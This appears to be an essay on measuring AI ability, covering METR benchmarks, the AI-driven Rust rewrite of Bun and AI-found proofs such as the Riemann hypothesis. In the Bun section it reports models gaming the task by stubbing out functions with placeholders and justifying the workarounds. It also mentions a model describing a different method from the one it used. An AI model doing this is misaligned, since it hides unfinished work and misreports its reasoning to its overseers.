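Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but their answers may be wrong. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The trial that measured a slowdown was under way in March 2025. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been.

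### Code that passes the tests

The benchmark on which models solved about half the problems, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 bugs and feature requests from real open-source projects. Software marks each solution by running tests, but a project's maintainers require more than passing tests before they accept a change. To study the difference, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 solutions by AI models without telling them who or what had written each one.

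The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would give an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. The models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores from those tests.

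Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which a regular contributor would have learned from earlier reviews. The models had only one attempt, whereas a person would normally get comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The most recent model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025 and improved on the previous Claude model mainly in code quality.

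Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in these projects are meant to check one particular change, so a good solution that works differently may fail. METR looked for such cases in its own sample and found one among 27 problems. In that sample, the tests passed bad work much more often than they failed good work.

### What counts as a two-hour task?

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first do the tasks to establish how long each one takes. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, much like the curve in the item response model, with the human time as the difficulty. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope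 of 1 for each doubling of task length would complete about 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

The two hours are the time a newcomer would need. METR hires people with about five years of relevant experience who have never seen the project, and compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. METR's original 2025 paper on the measure included problems from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the software. At that rate, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would take someone who knows the project about 30 to 90 minutes. Someone who reads an eight-hour horizon as a full day of an experienced employee's work could be far too optimistic.

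Models have also become too capable for METR's current tasks, and METR says that its results above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Reports, freelance projects and laboratory problems

Tests based on work outside programming give very different results, depending on the tasks they include. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9%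 for GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept. The models in both studies are now at least a year old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But both tests date from the same autumn, and models did nearly as well as experts on the other test while failing almost all of these projects.

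Differences between the tasks explain much of this contrast. GDPval tasks include the necessary background and require a document or something similar. The freelance projects were longer, and one bad element, such as a damaged video file, could make the whole project unusable. Suppose a project has 20 parts and a model does each part acceptably 85% of the time. If the failures are independent, all 20 will be acceptable only about 4% of the time.

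Scores on scientific work are also uneven. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), Song and colleagues had scientists break down research projects into the kinds of problem they involve. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on one kind and 0.23 on another. A scientist who saw only the average of those two scores, 0.54, would have misjudged how well GPT-5 could help with either.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

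The strongest evidence that models can now do long and difficult work comes from a programming project involving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun in 2021 in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. Memory management mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

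Rewriting a large program is risky. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that the old version keeps gaining features while the team writes the new one, so a nine-month job can take two years. But *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines in 11 days under Sumner's supervision, with up to about 64 copies working at once. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

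One copy would translate a file, two others would look for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth would correct it. The first complete version didn't work at all, and after Sumner reorganized the code, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The models worked through these in parallel, then through the failing tests, until every test passed on all six types of computer. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team has since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 faults in the old one. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't neutral, but the code is public and widely used.

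Many of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a check in Zig runs in every version of the program, but the Rust check that replaced it is left out of the version that users get. One of these checks also added a file to a list, so in the users' version the file was no longer added.

### What did the engineer know?

AI models wrote the Rust code, but Sumner made decisions that depended on having done similar work before. He had started Bun by translating another program by hand from one language to another, which taught him to translate everything at once instead of bit by bit. He also chose a very literal translation, so that colleagues who knew the old code would recognize the new. Before the models started, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Bun's usual patterns, and Claude turned the discussion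 into a written guide. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

Sumner also noticed when things went wrong. Within minutes, copies of the model were undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the models replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing models to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. When all the tests had passed, he checked that they had run. A less experienced supervisor might have accepted the placeholders or the test results. Willison (2026), a programmer who was not involved in the project, called it extremely sophisticated engineering with AI agents.

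Experience also helped the models in another way. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and they worked equally well on the new version because they are written in a third language. A good set of tests records many of the mistakes a team has made and wants to avoid repeating. The old program also showed exactly what the new one should do. So although the task was enormous, it had a complete specification and automatic marking, much like a benchmark. Most projects have neither, and somebody has to decide what the program should do.

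No one has measured how much Sumner's knowledge mattered, because no one has repeated the project without him. Researchers could give the same model and the same old program to engineers who know the program well, engineers who don't, and people who can't program, and compare the results. In a pilot with a similar design, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant a model and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. A later trial could vary the participants' experience instead of the model.

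### Which gaps have closed?

In March 2026, no model could learn an unfamiliar game, but at least one now can. Task length is also much less of an obstacle when software can check the result, as with the Bun translation. In April, METR reported that agents could already complete some programming tasks that would take a person weeks.

AI now seems to be speeding up AI research too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results of METR's 11-week study of this at Anthropic. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis, and it isn't clear that the finding applies to messier work. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial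 advance on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

AI models do worse at ordinary office work than their benchmark scores would lead one to expect. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capability index. The index could still be ranking the models correctly, because a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to do the work.

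Experienced people also still have to check what models produce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and differences in when those firms adopted AI tools. Programmers' productivity rose more than the firms' software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews of new code took longer, and a larger share of the code needed changes.

Suppose a new feature takes ten days: four for writing code, three for review and three for planning. If AI cuts the writing to one day but review grows to four, the feature takes eight days, only 20% less, even though programmers write the code four times as fast.

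## Does solving famous problems show deep understanding?

Mathematicians can leave much of the reviewing of a proof to *Lean*, a language for writing proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. People can therefore know that a proof is correct without reading it. In 2026, AI models solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, often with a Lean proof. These results are the hardest test so far of the process and goal claims. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that every major insight needs years of personal development. They also suggest that solving a problem is different from understanding it, because mathematicians say they still don't know why the Riemann hypothesis, one of the solved problems, is true.

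### Ten questions in February

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from current research in a project called First Proof. They wanted to find out whether AI systems could answer such questions without an expert's help. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought that six to eight of the ten had correct solutions across all the attempts.

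Combining attempts makes each system look better than it was. If four teams each had an independent 30% chance of solving each question, the four together would solve about 76% of them. The attempts included a lot of nonsense, and some wrong solutions came with claims that Lean had checked them. OpenAI didn't know which of its solutions were correct, so academics had to find out.

Even the correct solutions were hard to follow. Litt noticed that a human author usually makes the main idea and the main obstacle clear, and often invents useful new objects and terms, while the models "usually just plow ahead." Mathematicians make mistakes too, but Bessis points out that they can usually repair them, because their original idea was meaningful and roughly right. By the autumn, models were producing long proofs that passed Lean's checks, which dealt with Litt's complaint about correctness but not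 the one about clarity.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems is whether the speed of a smooth flow can ever become infinite. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

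The 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. Many agents probably repeated each other's work or followed approaches that failed. The finished proof doesn't show whether one agent had a deep idea early on or thousands searched until something worked.

The origin of the idea is also unclear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that a fluid can blow up without any outside force.

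*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Lean had checked that the theorem was true, but by a different argument from the one people were reading, so readers can't learn from the written version how the checked proof works. Anthropic's researchers found something similar on a tiny scale when a model added 36 and 59 by one method and described another.

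### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard formula predicts about 78,628, so it is wrong by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* is always less than

√x × log x / (8π)

once *x* is at least 2,657. For one million, this limit is about 550.

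Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends it to complex numbers *s*. The function's *zeros* are the values of *s* at which it equals zero. Each zero that matters adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the larger the zero's real part, the faster its wave grows. The hypothesis is that all these zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would keep the waves as small as possible.

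Nearly all mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, since computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception. Confirming it was still useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the conclusions of all of these are now theorems. But most mathematicians hoped a proof would explain why the hypothesis is true.

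### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem, so he had tried to learn every tool that might help. The main steps took about six weeks from 6 October, according to a timeline Claude compiled from records of their work.

They started from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov invented in the late 1960s for a similar problem about curves. To limit how many points a curve can have, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at each point, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 20 times over at every point, there are at most 50 points. A strong enough limit leads to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for curves, which André Weil first proved by other means in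 the 1940s.

Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating. The derivative of (x − 2)³ is 3(x − 2)², which is also zero at 2. But nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so Stepanov's method had no obvious counterpart for the primes. Alpöge had noticed two ideas in a simpler problem that might work together as a substitute, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. The substitute was the *theta lift*, an operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. A chain of theta lifts can take the place of repeated zeros, with each lift adding one more. Claude suggested that a count of primes up to *X* needs a chain of √X lifts, so a count up to one million would need 1,000. Alpöge thinks this step will astonish other mathematicians the most.

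He admits that he hasn't mastered much of what followed. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. His short description of the argument didn't help other experts much. One told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

### Seventeen million lines

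Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. He and Claude had also produced a version in ordinary mathematical language, but he decided it was too unreadable to publish. Its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 must be either more or less than 1/2. The whole version was more than 250,000 pages long, and reading it at five minutes a page for 2,000 hours a year would take about ten years.

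The checks took a day. A Lean proof can mislead if someone has altered a definition, for instance by defining "zero" to include only zeros with a real part of 1/2. The Lean community therefore confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the Riemann hypothesis and that several independently written checkers accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of functions related to zeta.

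Understanding the proof is taking longer. Within two days, Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had used three AI models to write a 265-page guide to the argument, covering only the zeta function. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but that inequality rests on 13 statements that the guide doesn't prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, so most of the original 17 million were not needed.

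A shorter program gives people much less to study, though it isn't an explanation. People clearly want to study the proof. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A week earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

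### The human-written proof

Nature's headline about the Riemann hypothesis also mentions a human-written proof, almost certainly *The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that appeared on the same day. Vakil (2026) posted it in *Hurried Announcement*, assuring readers that it was "all human, with no AI." Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been checking it for months. They had planned to spend another year improving it, but Alpöge's announcement changed their minds.

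EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) says that Masullo worked on the claimed proof for 12 years. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) explains how the argument builds on earlier work. In 1950, John Tate rewrote the zeta function as integrals, which let mathematicians apply calculus to questions about primes. Weil found a formula with primes on one side and the zeta function's zeros on the other, and in 1998 Alain Connes proved a version for any finite collection of primes. Masullo tries to extend this to all primes by cutting a large calculation into pieces and showing that all but finitely many contribute nothing. He then measures distances between functions so coarsely that only zeros within a narrow strip around 1/2 show up, and makes the strip as narrow as he likes.

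The draft is not yet an accepted proof. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage also doubts that the argument works, but warns in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that ChatGPT often raises "serious" objections to errors that are easy to fix.

The headlines about a contest between humans and machines were therefore misleading. Nobody understood the machine's complete proof, while Masullo could explain his draft, which may be wrong. If his approach can be made to work, it might give mathematicians the explanation they lack.

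### An answer that people understood within days

AI proofs aren't always hard to understand. In October, AI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a central assumption of computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Researchers had found methods that take roughly 2^(0.39n) steps. Most believed that the number multiplying *n* could never fall to zero, but in the running time of the AI's algorithm, it approaches zero as *n* grows.

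OpenAI published the refutation on 26 October with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). An algorithm is probably easier to understand than most proofs, because people can run it on small cases and see what each part does. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. It has no short algorithm at its centre that people could try out in this way.

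The answer alone also mattered more in this case. Most experts had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and used it to argue that many other problems are hard, so learning that it was false changed what they thought about all of those problems. Learning that the Riemann hypothesis is true changed few people's beliefs about the primes.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), specialists have also explained an earlier AI result, a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering." The hypothesis is that all the zeta function's zeros that matter lie to the left of some fixed line short of 1. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which puts them all at 1/2. How well people understand a proof seems to depend at least as much on its length, its subject and the effort they have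 put into it as on whether a machine found it.

### A proxy for understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao published a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution for years, until students could learn it from a textbook.

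The medallists think AI companies are breaking this link by treating famous problems as benchmarks. The companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. Students may also lose problems that would have taught them how to do research. The signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", though they also say AI could speed up real understanding.

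Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found that repeating this with fourth powers leads to a constant difference of 24, with fifth powers 120, and so on. None of this proved the theorem, but it helped him years later when a teacher covered the same topic.

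Gowers objects to the idea that all mathematicians have the same primary goal. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding so they can solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds of mathematician, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of them, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

That is a good objection to the claim about what mathematicians want. It doesn't remove the medallists' practical worry, because even a problem-solver needs to understand earlier solutions to find new ones, at least without a model's help. Both groups also relied on the old link between solving and understanding, since a problem-solver who proved a great theorem gave everyone else a new idea to study, whether or not that was the aim.

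### Who will explain the other results?

Persiflage is more cheerful and says that now that a proof exists, "the work on RH can begin." Conrad had called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Persiflage replies that throwing the proof away would have been absurd, and that proof and understanding used to come together but are now separate. Persiflage compares Alpöge to someone who found a book in an enormous library that other people can now try to read, but later accepted that this comparison gives Alpöge too little credit.

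Mathematical results produced by AI may go unread. In October, OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of them from a single prompt. If each result took three months to digest, one expert would need 94 years to get through them all. A young mathematician also gets little credit for explaining a theorem that someone else has already announced. Bessis, for example, had left academic research when he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that someone would write out the proof. He now thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone else's reason to do so.

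Tao, quoted by McBurnett, argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing proofs. The last stage of digestion is finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof." AI could do much of this work too, as Sernau's rewrite suggests, but people would have to judge whether the result had helped them understand.

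### Two definitions and a theorem

Bessis uses his own research to argue that proving theorems was never the hardest part. His second-best result is Theorem 0.5 in a paper on Garside categories, a topic in algebra. He knew it was true as soon as he thought of it, and the proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. He values two of the paper's definitions, 2.4 and 9.3, more than the theorem.

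Bessis later used Definition 9.3 to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He jokes that the David who solved the conjecture is a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. The theorem about sums of two squares is a simpler example. Once someone has thought of numbers of the form a + bi and defined their norm, the proof takes one line.

In his account, mathematicians rewarded theorems because a hard theorem was reliable evidence of a new concept, and concepts are difficult to judge directly. Because AI can now prove hard theorems without developing new concepts, he rejects the comparison of mathematics with chess and Go, where the rules are fixed and winning is the whole aim.

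His example shows only that definitions can be the hard part. He quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. Mathematicians find them by working on problems that can't be solved without them. A model working on a hard enough problem might also have to form new concepts. The theta lifts that stand in for repeated zeros look like a new concept. If number theorists adopt the idea and use it elsewhere, it will be hard to argue that the Riemann proof contains no conceptual advance, even though nobody could read the proof in its original form.

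The example of Go is encouraging. In 2016, the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol was one that experts first took for a mistake. Yates thinks the Riemann proof may be a similar moment for mathematics. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professional Go players made better and more original decisions after programs like AlphaGo appeared. The players had learned from moves that came with no explanation. But nobody can try out 17 million lines of Lean as easily as a Go player can try out a strange move in the next game.

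### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proof is tied to human insight. For most of history, mathematicians could understand a proof and pass it on, and it gave readers a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In practice, proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why they still work is that someone could in principle turn them into complete formal proofs, so mathematicians came to regard formal proofs as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof.

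The argument about trust is only partly convincing. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof, whereas most people can't check a difficult paper. Mathematicians already accept theorems that no single person can vouch for. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof of more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. But at least one person understood each part of that proof, while nobody understood some parts of the Riemann proof when Alpöge released his code.

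Requiring a proof to give people insight would also settle less than it seems to. By that standard, Claude hadn't proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, but everyone still knew that it was true, so mathematicians would need another word for what had given them that knowledge. "Empty" is also too strong, since hundreds of other theorems depended on the answer.

The mathematician Timothy Nguyen expects the standards of understanding to change instead. Something similar happened after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Many mathematicians objected that nobody could check the cases by hand. The profession came to accept the theorem, though it is less clear that mathematicians came to feel they understood it. People may learn to be content with knowing the outline of a proof and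 asking a model about the details. That would be a loss for someone who wants to adapt the argument to a new problem, unless the model can do that too.

### Does Claude understand its proof?

All of these positions concern what people understand. Whether Claude understands the proof is a separate question, and the answer depends on which abilities count as understanding. Claude suggested how long the chain of lifts should be, which required it to see what the lifts were for. The method also covers a family of functions besides zeta. A mathematician would normally take both as signs of understanding.

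A stricter test would use a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. It has the same kind of symmetry as zeta but also has zeros away from the line, so an explanation of the Riemann hypothesis should show which step of the argument fails for this function. An examiner could ask Claude to find that step, and then to say what would have to change for the argument to work in a case it doesn't yet cover. Mathematicians could try the same test on Masullo's draft, because an argument that also worked for the Davenport–Heilbronn function would have to be wrong.

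Good answers would show that the model can explain and adapt the proof, but not that it used the same ideas to find it. The 250,000 pages also suggest that Claude can't always identify which parts of an argument a reader needs.

### Whose insights were they?

The models drew heavily on ideas that people had already developed. The Riemann proof adapts Stepanov's method and uses decades of work on symmetrical functions. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, Gowers said that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution. Alpöge also learned from other machines, recognizing a version of Stepanov's method in one of OpenAI's earlier results.

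Human discoverers depend on earlier ideas too. Darwin needed Malthus's essay and Gould's verdict on the birds, and Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem with tools that other people had spent decades building. Discoverers should be judged by how much they add. To measure this for a model, researchers could train one only on texts from before a known breakthrough and see whether it made the breakthrough itself. However, older texts might not be enough to train a capable model.

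The 2026 results refute the strongest version of the view that major insights require long personal development. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), a Claude model found the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input, so no person had to spend years on the problem to produce that solution. Gowers leads a Cambridge group that has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and he concedes that language models now succeed without the group's insights.

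A weaker version of the claim is still true, because many people worked for several generations to develop the ideas that the models combined. Quanta Magazine says that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, also seems to have required the expertise of the human guiding it. Alpöge had spent years learning number theory, and he recognized which simpler problem was worth imitating. Persiflage can't tell how much of Alpöge's success was due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power. Anthropic could find out more by giving the same model and budget to several number theorists and to people with no training in the subject.

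People also chose all of these problems, after decades of work had shown they were important. In 1859, Riemann saw that the zeros of a function determine how the primes are distributed, and he guessed where the zeros are without being able to prove it. None of these results shows a model doing that. If a model did propose a question as good as Riemann's, mathematicians might need decades to recognize its value.
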